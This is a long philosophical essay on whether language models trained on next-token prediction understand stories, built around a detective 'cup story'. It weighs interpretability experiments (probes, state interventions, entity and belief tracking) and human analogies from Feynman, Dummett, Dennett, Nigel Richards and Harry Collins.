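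In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) gave 48 native English speakers short stories in which objects move between locations, then asked where a particular object had ended up. The easiest stories had one object in one place, and the hardest that people saw had three objects moving among three places. When readers had to write the answer, accuracy fell from 87% on the easiest stories to 65% on the hardest.

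The harder stories were also longer, so readers might have forgotten the earlier parts. To check this, Drożdż and Heilbron asked about some objects that had appeared early in the story and others that had appeared late. An object's position made no significant difference, but the number of things to track still did. This is what one would expect if readers keep a record of the situation that becomes harder to maintain as it grows. Their records were also often wrong, even though the stories were much simpler than a detective novel.

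Language models took the same test. One with only 410 million adjustable values did about as well as the people, and two with about 70 billion made almost no mistakes at any level. The models still did well when made-up words replaced the names of the objects, so they were not just guessing where such things usually belong. They had an advantage over the human readers because they could refer to the whole story while answering. But naming the correct location, like naming the correct culprit, does not show how a model arrived at its answer.

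### Reading an internal state and changing it

While a network processes a text, it holds a long list of numbers for each token and revises the list in successive stages called layers. These lists are the network's internal states. Interpretability researchers can try to read these states and can also change them.

Researchers usually read these numbers by training a small separate program, called a probe, to recover a fact from them. For the cup story, a researcher could write several thousand variants with different people at the piano, record the model's numbers just before it names the thief, and train a probe to identify who was playing. If the probe also works on new variants, the numbers contain that information, but the model may never use it. A powerful probe may also work out the answer itself from traces of the story's wording in the numbers.

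A better test of whether the model uses the information is to change the numbers in its internal state and watch the output. The researcher leaves the words of version one alone but alters the part of the state that the probe decodes as "Ada was at the piano" so that it decodes as "Cora was at the piano". If the model now names Ada, it was using that information. The same change should also affect its answer about whether Ada could have been in the study, but not its answer about her debts. Otherwise the researcher may only have made the word "Ada" more likely. As a control, a random change of the same size should have none of these effects.

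Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference between correlation and representation with a case from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a feature, meaning a direction in the space of the model's possible internal states, that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. This showed only a correlation. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge and said that it was the bridge. Drawing on other philosophers, Beckmann and Queloz suggest that a state represents something only if it helps to cause the system's behaviour in a way that explains the system's success. The experiment is better evidence that the feature causes behaviour than that it explains the model's success, because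 no ordinary text would push the feature to ten times its maximum.

### Board positions and hidden causes

An influential early case comes from the board game Othello. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board or the rules. Using probes, they could still read the position of the discs from the network's internal states. When they altered those states as if a disc had been flipped, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. Drożdż and Heilbron note that this worked even for positions that no real game can reach, so the network could not have memorised them.

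An Othello player can always see the whole board, but the most important fact in a mystery stays hidden, and the reader can only become more or less confident about it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of prediction in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They call Sutskever's intuition about prediction and understanding natural but not formal, and offer a way to make it exact.

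Their simplest example is a source that repeatedly prints 0, then 1, then the result of a coin toss (0 or 1). A predictor that starts reading at a random point gives each of the three steps a 1/3 probability of being next. When a token arrives, the predictor multiplies each step's probability by the chance that the step would produce that token, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the token is 0, the "print 0" step keeps its 1/3 because it always produces 0, the "print 1" step drops to 0 because it never does, and the coin toss drops to 1/6 because it does so half the time. Rescaling gives a probability of 2/3 that the token came from the "print 0" step and 1/3 that it came from the coin toss. The source will therefore print 1 next with probability 2/3, and otherwise restart the cycle with 0.

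| Tokens so far | The step that comes next | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | each of the three, 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | "print 1", 2/3; "print 0", 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 01 | coin toss, certain | 1/2 |
| 10 | "print 0", 1/2; "print 1", 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 010 | "print 0", certain | 0 |
| 100 | "print 1", certain | 1 |

After 01 and after 10, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A predictor that looked only one token ahead could treat the two sequences alike, but it would then be worse at predicting the token after that, because 010 must continue with 0 and 100 must continue with 1. The best predictor therefore keeps track of more than it needs for the next token. A reader's suspicions work in much the same way. Learning that Ben was with the constable hardly helps a reader predict the next few words of the cup story, but it helps a great deal when the inspector begins to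 name the thief.

Shai and colleagues trained small networks on two less predictable sources and calculated what an ideal predictor would believe after each sequence. A linear probe could read those beliefs from the networks' internal states. For one source, the ideal beliefs form a fractal when plotted, and the probe's output reproduced it. The fractal disappeared when the researchers shuffled which beliefs belonged to which sequence. For the other source, sequences that imply different futures often lead to the same next-token prediction. The network kept distinctions that predicting the next token alone did not require. Distances between the beliefs read from the network closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

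This is some of the best support for the claim that training on prediction tends to produce an inner model of whatever generates the text. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the same arrangement in recurrent networks, which have a different design. But the sources in the original experiments had only a few hidden states and two or three tokens, and Shai and colleagues say they had not tested whether the networks use each belief to work out the next. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a test of that kind, which changes an internal state and checks whether the predictions change as the known source requires.

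### Who believes what, and where things are

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) intervened on stories in ordinary English. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills one opaque container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, and should answer "unknown" if that person did not see it filled. The researchers studied three models, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using 80 stories whose questions the model answered correctly.

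The researchers ran the model on pairs of stories and copied internal states from one run into the other. Suppose the question is what Carla believes her own container holds. In the original story the answer is coffee, the drink mentioned second. In the other story Carla's drink is tea, and it is mentioned first. When the researchers copied the state at the final token from a late layer, the model's answer to the original story changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by that point the state contained the answer itself. When they copied it from somewhat earlier layers, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied state apparently represented something like "the drink mentioned first", which was beer in the original story.

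Prakash and colleagues conclude that the model labels characters, objects and drinks by their order of appearance, links the labels that belong together, and looks up the right combination when it is asked a question. If a sentence says that Carla can observe Bob's actions, another label connects her to what he did. When the researchers copied the model's internal states for such a sentence into a story where she cannot observe him, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink.

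This is close to what the cup story would require. The model's answer depends on an internal record of who did what and who saw it, and the researchers could change the answer by changing the record. The surprising "beer" result is especially strong evidence because they had predicted it from their account of the mechanism, and simply transferring the other story's answer could not have produced it. But the record has only two characters and two objects, and labels for order of appearance would work just as well without any knowledge of what beer is.

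Other experiments suggest that models do not usually keep a complete record as they read. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and then the start of a sentence listing what one box contained. At the last token before the answer, probes on CodeLlama-13B could detect whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for which box each object was in were less than 30% accurate, compared with about 12% for guessing. The model seems to have gathered the facts about one box when it had to answer, without first working out where everything was.

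*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. In its stories, people walk between rooms, picking up and putting down objects. If Mary picks up a football and goes to the garden, the football is now in the garden, although no sentence says so. One of Liu's programs used the internal states of the model Qwen2.5-7B to recover each object's location after each sentence with 98.1% accuracy. But that program predicted where each person was and who was holding what, carried these facts forward from sentence to sentence, and applied a built-in rule that an object is wherever its holder is. A similar program that predicted the objects' locations directly reached 51.5%, and one that had the rule but treated each sentence separately reached 46.2%. The internal states evidently indicate what each sentence changes, but the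 successful program may itself have stored much of the information from earlier sentences.

A model may still understand a story if it assembles the facts only when a question comes up. People do not work out every consequence of a story as they read it either. A reader of the cup story may not think about where Ben was until the inspector starts looking from face to face. Whether the model assembles the facts correctly matters more, and the box experiment found a serious weakness there.

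When an instruction removes an object, the model marks it as removed. Tang and colleagues could read this mark at both the object's name and the box number. Erasing the mark at the object's name often made the model list the object again. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect, even though probes could read the mark there at least as well. The model mostly treated the object as gone from everywhere, but a researcher using only probes could easily have concluded that it represented which box the object had left.

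The original test could not distinguish this rule from the right one because no two boxes held the same kind of object, so "gone from this box" and "gone from everywhere" gave the same answers. Once the researchers had found the mechanism inside the model, they knew where it would fail. They put a pill in each of two boxes, removed one, and asked about the other box. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the remaining pill 56% of the time, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so 27% of the time. Erasing the mark brought the pill back into the answer in about three quarters of these cases.

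The result also supports the standard objection to the argument's second premise. On the original boxes, a model could use a crude rule for striking out words instead of tracking what was where. A model that struck suspects off a list the same way might name the right thief in both versions of the cup story, but fail to put Ada back on the list after the household admitted they had made up the piano. On a task comparable to putting Ada back, the larger model almost never left out an object that had been taken out of one box and then put into another, whereas the smaller model left out such objects in 62% of cases.

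### Events that the text has not reached

A detective story depends on what will happen as well as what has happened, so researchers have also looked for signs that models prepare for later parts of a text. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku planned rhymes. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", the model had features active for possible final words such as "rabbit" before it wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line in "habit" instead and adjusted the words leading up to it, so the planned word influenced the earlier words in the line too.

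*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites later experiments on rhymes in which the effects varied with the model and the position of the change. In its own study, which is about plot, four models each wrote 500 stories when told to "Write a long story". Another model then picked out the main events and labelled them by whether they changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Using the internal state at the end of one event, probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than base rates did. But beyond the next event, they did not reliably do better than programs that saw only the text so far. The models' internal states may therefore reflect what the story already makes likely, with no plan for how it will end.

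Jung and colleagues also tried to change the plot by pushing the internal states of OLMo, a model with 32 billion parameters, in the direction that their probe associated with changes in relationships. At a fairly high strength, this raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and pushing the opposite way lowered it by 24. The same method failed with Gemma, although its coming events were the easiest of all to read. Pushing in either direction made relationship events rarer, and many of the stories broke down. The OLMo result does not show that the model normally uses this direction to choose the next event, because the researchers applied the push at every token.

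Some parts of a network seem to deal with stories in general. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for components that became more active the more a passage resembled a narrative, judged by its characters, sequence of events and imagined world. Removing these components hurt the prediction of narrative text more than other text, while removing random ones did not. In Gemma and Llama models, removing the narrative-related components also harmed story completion more than answers about elementary science. However, many of these components responded mainly to punctuation at the ends of sentences, which may just be more regular in stories. Components like these could help with any mystery, but they are not a model of the events in a particular one. None of these experiments looked for an internal record of who committed a crime.

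### Accurate orbits and a false law

The history of astronomy shows that good prediction does not require the right explanation. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets because he knew that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a gravitational force, which also accounts for much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict the positions of planets would make a similar advance. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further on the forces that act on the planets. If it had learned something like Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict these forces correctly. Instead, the forces it predicted were badly wrong and followed nonsensical laws,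 which differed from one set of solar systems to another.

The method does not look at internal states at all. It examines how a trained model generalises when it learns something new from a small amount of data. In the simplest version, the researchers invent many yes-or-no tasks in which the right answer depends only on the true situation, such as the position on a game board. After the model has learned each task from a few examples, they compare its answers on pairs of new inputs:

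respect for the situation = probability of the same answer, given that the situations are the same

distinction between situations = 1 − probability of the same answer, given that the situations differ

A model that always answers yes scores perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second, so a good result requires high scores on both. For the cup story, a model should apply what it learns from one telling to a differently worded telling of the same events, but not automatically to one in which Cora was at the piano.

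Vafa and colleagues found that, in Othello, models tended to generalise more by which moves were legal next than by the board itself. They could treat two different boards as similar if both allowed the same moves. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a network has an internal board and uses it to predict moves, because a model can compute the position for one task and still not use it when learning another. But the result is evidence against assuming that a system automatically applies an internal model wherever it would help.

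The failure with the planets may have depended on the details of training. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and it never learned this well. They gave a network ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise to its training data to make it more robust. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, its internal states came to represent Newton's forces, apparently because it could no longer make its predictions by extending a long record of past positions.

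Learning to predict well can therefore produce either kind of inner model, depending on what data the network receives and how the data are presented. The last step of this remedy would not work for a detective novel, because the last two pages rarely contain the decisive alibi, whereas a planet's two latest positions are enough to determine where it goes next. A model has to use distant text to continue the novel, and it can then also rely on habits and repeated phrases in that text.

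### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of evidence inside a network.

| Tier | What the network has | In the cup story |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | A single feature that responds to many descriptions of the same thing | "At the piano" and "in the village with the constable" both count as being elsewhere |
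| State-of-the-world understanding | Links between features that record facts, including facts that change | Ada was at the piano, Ben was in the village and Cora was alone |
| Principled understanding | A compact procedure that covers many separate facts | Nobody can be in two places at once, so anyone who was elsewhere is innocent, whatever their name |

The Golden Gate Bridge feature belongs to the conceptual tier, and the record of Bob and Carla's drinks belongs to the state-of-the-world tier. For the principled tier, Beckmann and Queloz point to networks that memorise their training examples for a long time and then suddenly begin to get new ones right. The network's internal complexity usually falls when this happens, as if a short general method had replaced a long list of memorised examples.

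Solving a mystery from its clues takes all three tiers of understanding. A reader has to recognise an alibi even when the word never appears, keep track of who has one, and see why having one matters. But a model can arrive at the right name without any of this, for example by favouring quiet secretaries as culprits. Beckmann and Queloz stress that the higher mechanisms do not replace the lower ones. The same network can contain memorised passages, rough rules of thumb and general procedures, working in parallel. They therefore ask which mechanisms produce a particular answer, rather than placing language models as a whole on one tier.

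This seems the right question for the cup story, and it makes the evidence easier to interpret. A model can contain both a general procedure and a shortcut, so finding one does not rule out the other or show which produced a given answer. In the box experiment, the model had marked which box an object had left, but its answers depended mostly on the cruder mark. Similarly, a model could have the right account of a mystery but name the wrong person because gossip had more influence on its answer.

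### Whether a record of the events is enough

Suppose that researchers found all the evidence they could want: changing a model's internal record of who was at the piano changed every answer that it should, and no others. Even this might not show that the model understood the story, because a program used in one of the experiments above would respond in the same way. To label the stories about Mary and the football, Liu used a simulator, which updates a table of people and objects after each event. In one of the two collections, it agreed with all 11,000 of the original answers about where objects were. Changing an entry in the table would change the simulator's later answers accordingly, but hardly anyone would say that it understands the stories.

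One reply is that the simulator can handle walking, picking up and putting down, but cannot represent a debt, a false rumour or a window broken from the inside. A language model's record could cover all of these and support many different tasks, such as retelling the story from Ada's point of view. This is a good reply, but it implies that having and using a record is not enough for understanding. The record must also cover enough of the story and serve a wide enough range of purposes. Understanding would then require both the abilities on Hills's list and an inner model that explains them.

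A record of events may also leave out why the events matter to each other. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, a study in formal logic, recalls a standard philosophical example. Someone tells a child that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child now knows why there was a fire, but cannot explain how wiring could start one and so does not understand why it happened. Wei expresses the difference by the number of explanations a person must have. If K means "the person knows that" and t : φ means "t explains φ", then

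knowing why φ: there is a t such that K(t : φ)

understanding why φ: there are a t₁ and a t₂ such that K(t₂ : (t₁ : φ))

Understanding requires a further explanation, t₂, of why the original explanation, t₁, works. In the cup story, φ is the fact that Ada did not take the cup, and t₁ is that she was at the piano for the whole hour. The further explanation t₂ is that the thief had to be in the study during that hour, and nobody can play the piano in one room while stealing a cup from another.

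A system with a perfect table of who was where, and a rule that rules out anyone who was at the piano, has at most t₁. On this account, the system needs its record to understand why Ada is innocent, but having the record is not enough. Beckmann and Queloz should agree, since the explanation it lacks is the kind of connection they place in the principled tier. Wei also treats understanding as a matter of degree, ranging from a minimal grasp of an explanation to an ideal that nobody reaches. The system could then have a minimal understanding of Ada's innocence, while an ordinary reader understands it better.

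The right change to the story would show the difference between them. In both versions the household heard the piano, but nobody reports seeing who was playing. If the inspector then found a gramophone behind the curtains and a recording of the same piece, a reader who understood why the music cleared Ada would see at once that it no longer does. A system that only strikes off whoever was at the piano would have no basis for changing its answer.

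## Carrying on an activity without grasping its point

People can carry out every step of a task correctly without knowing what it is for. Metaphysician Undercover, the forum member who had argued that a predictor needs only the author's habits, used this fact against the detective novel example in the same October 2025 discussion. Pierre-Normand had assumed that one must understand a story to continue it in a rationally consistent way. Metaphysician Undercover replied that it is enough "to carry on with the author's activity in a consistent way", and gave the example of people who call themselves cogs in a wheel and keep an activity going without understanding what they are doing.

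Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. People who are cogs in a wheel continue an activity consistently without understanding it.
2. So continuing an activity consistently does not require understanding it.
3. Writing a story is an activity, and a system that supplies the next words continues it.

Therefore a system can continue a story consistently without understanding the story.

The second step does not hold for every activity. A porter can carry a box of letters without knowing what they say, but could not translate them without that knowledge. The cogs show only that some activities can go on without understanding, so the argument still needs a reason to think that continuing a story is one of them.

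A cog can miss the point of a whole activity and still understand the point of a step within it. A clerk who checks insurance claims may have no idea how the company makes money, yet know exactly why an unsigned claim has to go back. Similarly, someone who mistook the cup story for a police report would not know that its author meant to entertain, or that the gossip about Ada was there to mislead, but they could still see that the piano clears her. Sutskever's argument requires only that much understanding, because the culprit's name depends on the alibis and not on the purpose of mysteries. A model might therefore miss the point of fiction in general and still understand the events of this story.

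### Rules that leave out the aim

The British philosopher Michael Dummett made the point more sharply in "Truth" (1959). The rules of chess specify how the pieces move and which final positions count as a win, a loss or a draw, but not that the players are trying to win. If the rules just labelled these outcomes A, B and C, someone could follow them perfectly without knowing which one to play for. Dummett was writing about truth rather than machines. He thought that a theory which merely sorts statements into true and false similarly leaves out that speakers aim to say what is true.

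A system could follow rules for writing a consistent ending to a mystery without aiming to solve the crime. It could name only people who appear in the story, contradict no alibi and keep to the past tense.

Language models, however, learn from records of play rather than rule books, and the aim of the game can be inferred from those records. Suppose a chess position allows 30 legal moves, one of which is checkmate. A predictor based only on the rules gives each move a probability of 1/30, so its loss on the winning move is 3.40. A predictor that also accounts for what players are trying to do might give that move a probability of 0.90, for a loss of 0.11. The players' aim is therefore one of the most useful things a predictor of chess games can learn. Similarly, learning that authors try to mislead their readers helps a model predict mysteries.

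Dummett's point still applies in a subtler form, because knowing that players aim to win is different from aiming to win. A pretrained model that continues a game between two beginners should predict a beginner's blunder, even if it could find a better move. Similarly, if it continues a mystery by a careless author, it should have the wrong suspect convicted. Post-training can change this by rewarding wins or correct answers. Such rewards may or may not give a system an aim of its own, but its moves will then at least make sense given the goal of winning.

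The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called skill of this kind "competence without comprehension". He modelled the idea on the work of Charles Darwin and the mathematician Alan Turing. Natural selection produces efficient and complex organisms although nothing in the process understands them. Before electronic computers, a "computer" was a person employed to do calculations, and people assumed that the job required understanding arithmetic. Turing realised that the work could be broken into steps simple enough for a machine to carry out.

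Dennett took the slogan to mean that comprehension is an effect of many competences, though the slogan sounds like support for the cog argument. In a transcript published by Big Think, he says that we send children to university because we think comprehension is the source of competence, and that Turing and Darwin showed that this is backwards. If he is right, no single competence proves comprehension, but a system that acquired enough of them could come to comprehend, as people do. A sceptic who uses the slogan against language models therefore has to say which competences they lack.

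### People who carry on without understanding

Some people have carried on an activity while lacking part of what it seems to require. Their cases make it easier to judge whether continuing a story is like a cog's work.

| Person | What they carry on | What they lack | Where they would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk in a wartime calculating room | One step of a long calculation | What the numbers stand for | Repairing or improving the method |
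| Scrabble champion without French | Games of French-language Scrabble | The meanings of the words | A conversation in French |
| Student who recites physics | Answers to standard questions | How the statements apply to things | The same question in unfamiliar words |
| Sociologist who answers as a physicist | Expert talk about gravitational waves | Mathematical and laboratory practice | A calculation or an experiment |

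During the Second World War, the laboratory at Los Alamos needed enormous calculations to work out how much energy an atomic bomb would release. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, describes how the staff tested their procedure before the IBM calculating machines arrived. They filled a room with women, each of whom used a mechanical calculator to do a single operation. One woman only cubed the number on a card and passed the card on. This was much faster than having each person do every step, and it matched the speed the staff had predicted for the machines. The women could do their work without knowing what the calculation was about, so the procedure was Turing's idea carried out with people. Some of the laboratory's human calculators did know roughly what their work was for. In a recollection published by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, one remembers knowing that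 the work was connected with the war and might end it quickly, and not asking any questions.

Clever young soldiers with some engineering ability ran the IBM machines. The Army had told them nothing about the numbers they punched into cards, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them what they were working on, they finished nine problems in three months. They also began to invent improvements, such as a quick way to repair a mistake. An error on one card spread to neighbouring cards with every cycle of the calculation, so the soldiers ran a small deck of the affected cards separately, at higher speed, until it caught up with the main deck and could replace the bad part.

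That ninefold increase can't be credited to understanding alone. Feynman had replaced a supervisor who neglected the work because he was absorbed in making the machines print tables of arctangents, and the group had also started running several problems through the machines at once. The soldiers were presumably also keener once they knew they were helping to win a war. Still, the story suggests that an operator could do each step correctly without knowing its purpose, but needed some understanding of how the steps fitted together to repair and improve the procedure.

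Feynman thought that even following rules could require understanding. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, workers were learning to separate and purify uranium without knowing what could make it explode. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited and found them wheeling around a tank of uranium solution, and they planned to handle the purified material the same way. The Army had calculated that the plant would never hold enough uranium to be dangerous, but had overlooked that water slows neutrons down, which makes a far smaller amount dangerous. Feynman later found large lots of boxes on both sides of the same wall, a danger that a limit on the number of boxes in each room would not have prevented.

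Feynman told a colonel who wanted him to give the staff safety rules without the physics that nobody could obey a set of rules without understanding how it all worked. His own room of women shows that this is too strong as a general claim. It is more plausible when people keep meeting situations that the rules do not cover. Mysteries keep presenting such situations because their authors look for arrangements of clues that readers have not seen before.

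The Scrabble player is Nigel Richards, a New Zealander who won the French-language world championship in 2015 without speaking French. According to DW's *The French-language Scrabble champion doesn't speak French* (2015), he beat 74 other players after spending nine weeks memorising the official word list, and his opponent in the final was a native speaker. In WGBH's *Winner of French Scrabble Title Does Not Speak French* (2015), a friend says he won't know what the words mean. Richards later won the Spanish-language world title without speaking Spanish. *A New Zealander studied for a year to win the Spanish world Scrabble title* (Graham-McLay, 2024) reports that he lost one game out of 24, while the runner-up, a Spanish speaker, won 18.

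Richards's case does not support the cog argument. He put down one French word after another without knowing the language, but he understands the point of Scrabble, which is to outscore the opponent, and the point of his own moves. For the Spanish title he had to adjust his play to different tile values and thousands of extra long words. Scrabble does not require knowing the language, since its rules depend only on which combinations of letters the word list allows. Continuing a mystery is different, because whether "Cora" is right depends on what the sentence about the piano means. Someone who knew only which strings of letters are French words could not solve the cup story in French. Richards's case still shows that outsiders can easily misjudge what a performance requires, since most people would have guessed that a French-language champion had to know French.

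Feynman's students are the best human example for the cog argument. In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!*, he describes teaching physics in Brazil in the early 1950s. His students could say that light reflected at a certain angle is polarised, meaning that its waves all vibrate in one direction, and which direction that is. He gave them strips of polaroid, which lets through only light that vibrates in one direction, and asked how they could find that direction for a single strip. Nobody knew, even after he suggested looking at the light reflected from the bay outside. When they looked at the water through the strips and turned them, they were amazed to find that the light was polarised.

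These students could answer standard questions perfectly, but they failed when the same question came up without its usual words, much like the language models that defined a rhyme scheme correctly and then broke it. Feynman told the story decades later, and he had taught in Portuguese, which he had only recently learned, so the students' silence may have had other causes too. If the story is roughly right, people can produce correct sentences about a subject without understanding it, but a small change in the question is enough to show that they don't understand.

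Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, coped much better with unfamiliar questions. He had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time, but had never done their research himself. *Experiments with Interactional Expertise* (2006) describes a test of his knowledge. One gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions that needed no mathematics, and Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered them. Nine researchers in the field then compared the answers. Seven of the researchers could not tell which set came from the physicist, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

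Collins calls what he had acquired interactional expertise, the ability to talk about a field as its practitioners do, learned by talking with them. He counts this as real understanding of the field, which seems right, since he could correctly answer questions he had not prepared for. His success is therefore poor evidence that one can talk correctly without understanding, and better evidence that one can learn to understand a good deal through talk alone. The test was small, though, and asking him to do a single calculation would probably have shown that he was not a practitioner. He also learned from people who could correct him and whose everyday world he shared, whereas a model learns from text without either advantage.

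### Matching the style and following the reasons

A continuation can be consistent with the earlier text in style, keeping the same tense, vocabulary and tone and leading to the sort of ending the genre favours. It can also be consistent with the reasons, agreeing with the facts and arguments already given. In version one of the cup story, "The thief is Ada", followed by a gasp from the household, matches the style but goes against the reasons, because Ada was at the piano.

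Carrying on the author's activity "in a consistent way" could mean keeping up a style or staying consistent with reasons. Keeping up a style may take very little understanding. The classifier that picked the right endings in the Story Cloze Test from their wording had never seen the stories. But if the cog argument is about consistency with reasons, it needs the much more surprising claim that a system could keep giving the name that the clues support, in one new story after another, without being sensitive to the clues.

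A system is sensitive to reasons if its answer changes when the reasons change and stays the same when only irrelevant details do. Swapping Ada and Cora at the piano should change the name it gives. Replacing the piano with a harp, or making Cora talkative, should not. Adding the gramophone should make Ada a suspect again. Across an open range of relevant changes, a system that didn't respond to them could keep giving correct answers only by luck or by using Block's imaginary lookup table. Staying consistent with reasons for long enough therefore requires being sensitive to them, almost by definition.

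Metaphysician Undercover could accept this and deny that such sensitivity amounts to understanding. A spreadsheet's total changes when someone alters an entry but not when someone alters the font, and nobody thinks the spreadsheet understands the accounts. The point is fair for simple cases, but the person who built the spreadsheet decided in advance which entries count, and the designers of the calculation at Los Alamos did the same for the woman who cubed numbers. The reader of a mystery has to make that decision. The decisive fact may be that the glass fell on one side of the window, or that a crutch is under the wrong arm, and part of the reader's task is to recognise that fact as a reason.

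Pierre-Normand thinks understanding lies in this kind of sensitivity. He compares a model's choice of the next word to a person's quick intuition, and thinks the model shows its guess was no accident if it can then spell out a cogent argument for it. But a model could invent the argument after guessing, so how its answers change when the facts change is better evidence.

### The actor who plays Oppenheimer

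Pierre-Normand's main reply to the cog argument is an analogy. An actor playing the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer on stage has read a great deal about Oppenheimer's life but has studied no physics beyond middle school. Another actor, playing a PhD student, departs from the script and asks a question about physics. The actor playing Oppenheimer may be able to improvise an answer that sounds scientific and satisfies most of the audience. But to keep giving answers that physicists in the audience would judge correct, the actor would have to understand the questions and the physics. Pierre-Normand thinks that many models up to GPT-3.5 improvised like the actor, and that the models of October 2025 could answer correctly or were very close to doing so.

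The analogy depends on the answers being *reliably* correct, because it is not hard to impress experts once. Feynman did it by accident when two Oak Ridge engineers showed him the blueprints of their new plant. He did not know what one of the most common symbols meant and had waited too long to ask. He pointed at one and asked what would happen if "this valve" got stuck, expecting to hear that it was a window. The engineers traced the pipes on the drawings and told him he was right. His escort thought he was a genius. If a bluff has a one in five chance of working, the chance of ten in a row working is about one in ten million.

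Collins complicates the analogy, because he satisfied a panel of physicists without being a physicist. But he had prepared by spending several decades learning what physicists think and why, and by then he understood a lot of physics. It may be impossible to prepare that thoroughly without learning the subject.

Pierre-Normand illustrates how models have improved with Einstein's riddle, a well-known logic puzzle. GPT-4 worked systematically, but its small slips compounded until its reasoning became incoherent, and it took a different approach each time. Two later models, which he thinks were o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved the riddle on the first try. He argues that if these models were copying anyone's habits, they were copying "general habits of rational deliberation". This is a good reply to the objection about authors' habits, because a person with a reliable habit of reasoning well does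 reason well. But the riddle is a poor test, since its solution has been on the internet for years.

Metaphysician Undercover accepted that the models had become much better at what they do, but still asked why that should put them in a new category, "instead of that they have just gotten better at doing the same old thing?" A higher score does not by itself show that a model reaches its answers in a new way. But whether two performances are "the same thing" depends on how one describes them. A child who has memorised the multiplication table up to ten and a child who has learned long multiplication both answer multiplication questions, and under that description the second is merely better at it. Yet the first child recalls products while the second works them out, which is why only the second can multiply 47 by 86. "Predicts the next token" similarly covers both completing "fish and chips"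 and naming a murderer, so we have to look at how a system does each to find out whether they differ in kind.

In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) criticise the "Just an X" sceptic, who argues that a language model cannot think because it is just a next-token predictor, or just something else equally simple. They believe that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, and they start from plain observations of what it does, such as answering questions. That starting point will not persuade everyone, because a critic can doubt that a system which produces the right name has answered anything. Cappelen and Dever also warn against the "Performance-Existence Fallacy" of concluding from poor performance that an ability does not exist. This warning also counts against Pierre-Normand, who cites older models' mistakes as evidence that they did not understand, since those mistakes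 are compatible with partial understanding.

He does not need a sharp boundary in any case. If understanding comes in degrees, a model could come to understand through steady improvement, with no single step at which it began to do something new, just as there is no first word that a beginner really reads.

### A proof that nobody had written

A system cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a certain kind of logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The computer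 scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

In the analogy, the actor has now correctly answered a question that had defeated every physicist in the audience and that scientific-sounding phrases could not answer. Habit is also an unlikely explanation. Researchers had relied on the hypothesis in many of their own results, so a system that simply carried on as they did would have assumed it again. Instead, the system refuted it, and the reasons supported the refutation.

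The refutation counts against the claim that no machine of this type can follow reasons. It is not direct evidence of how far pretraining on next-token prediction alone would have taken the machine, because developers also train such systems by reinforcement learning, which can reward a proof for being correct.

A checking program can't by itself explain how a system finds a long proof. The system must also choose promising steps far more often than chance would. If it proposed steps blindly and a checker rejected the bad ones, the two could in principle find a proof although neither followed an argument. But with ten possible continuations at each of fifty steps, there would be 10^50 sequences to try, which makes blind search hopeless. The system can make some errors, but if it relies on a checker to catch them, it has a weaker grasp of the reasons than a system that notices them itself.

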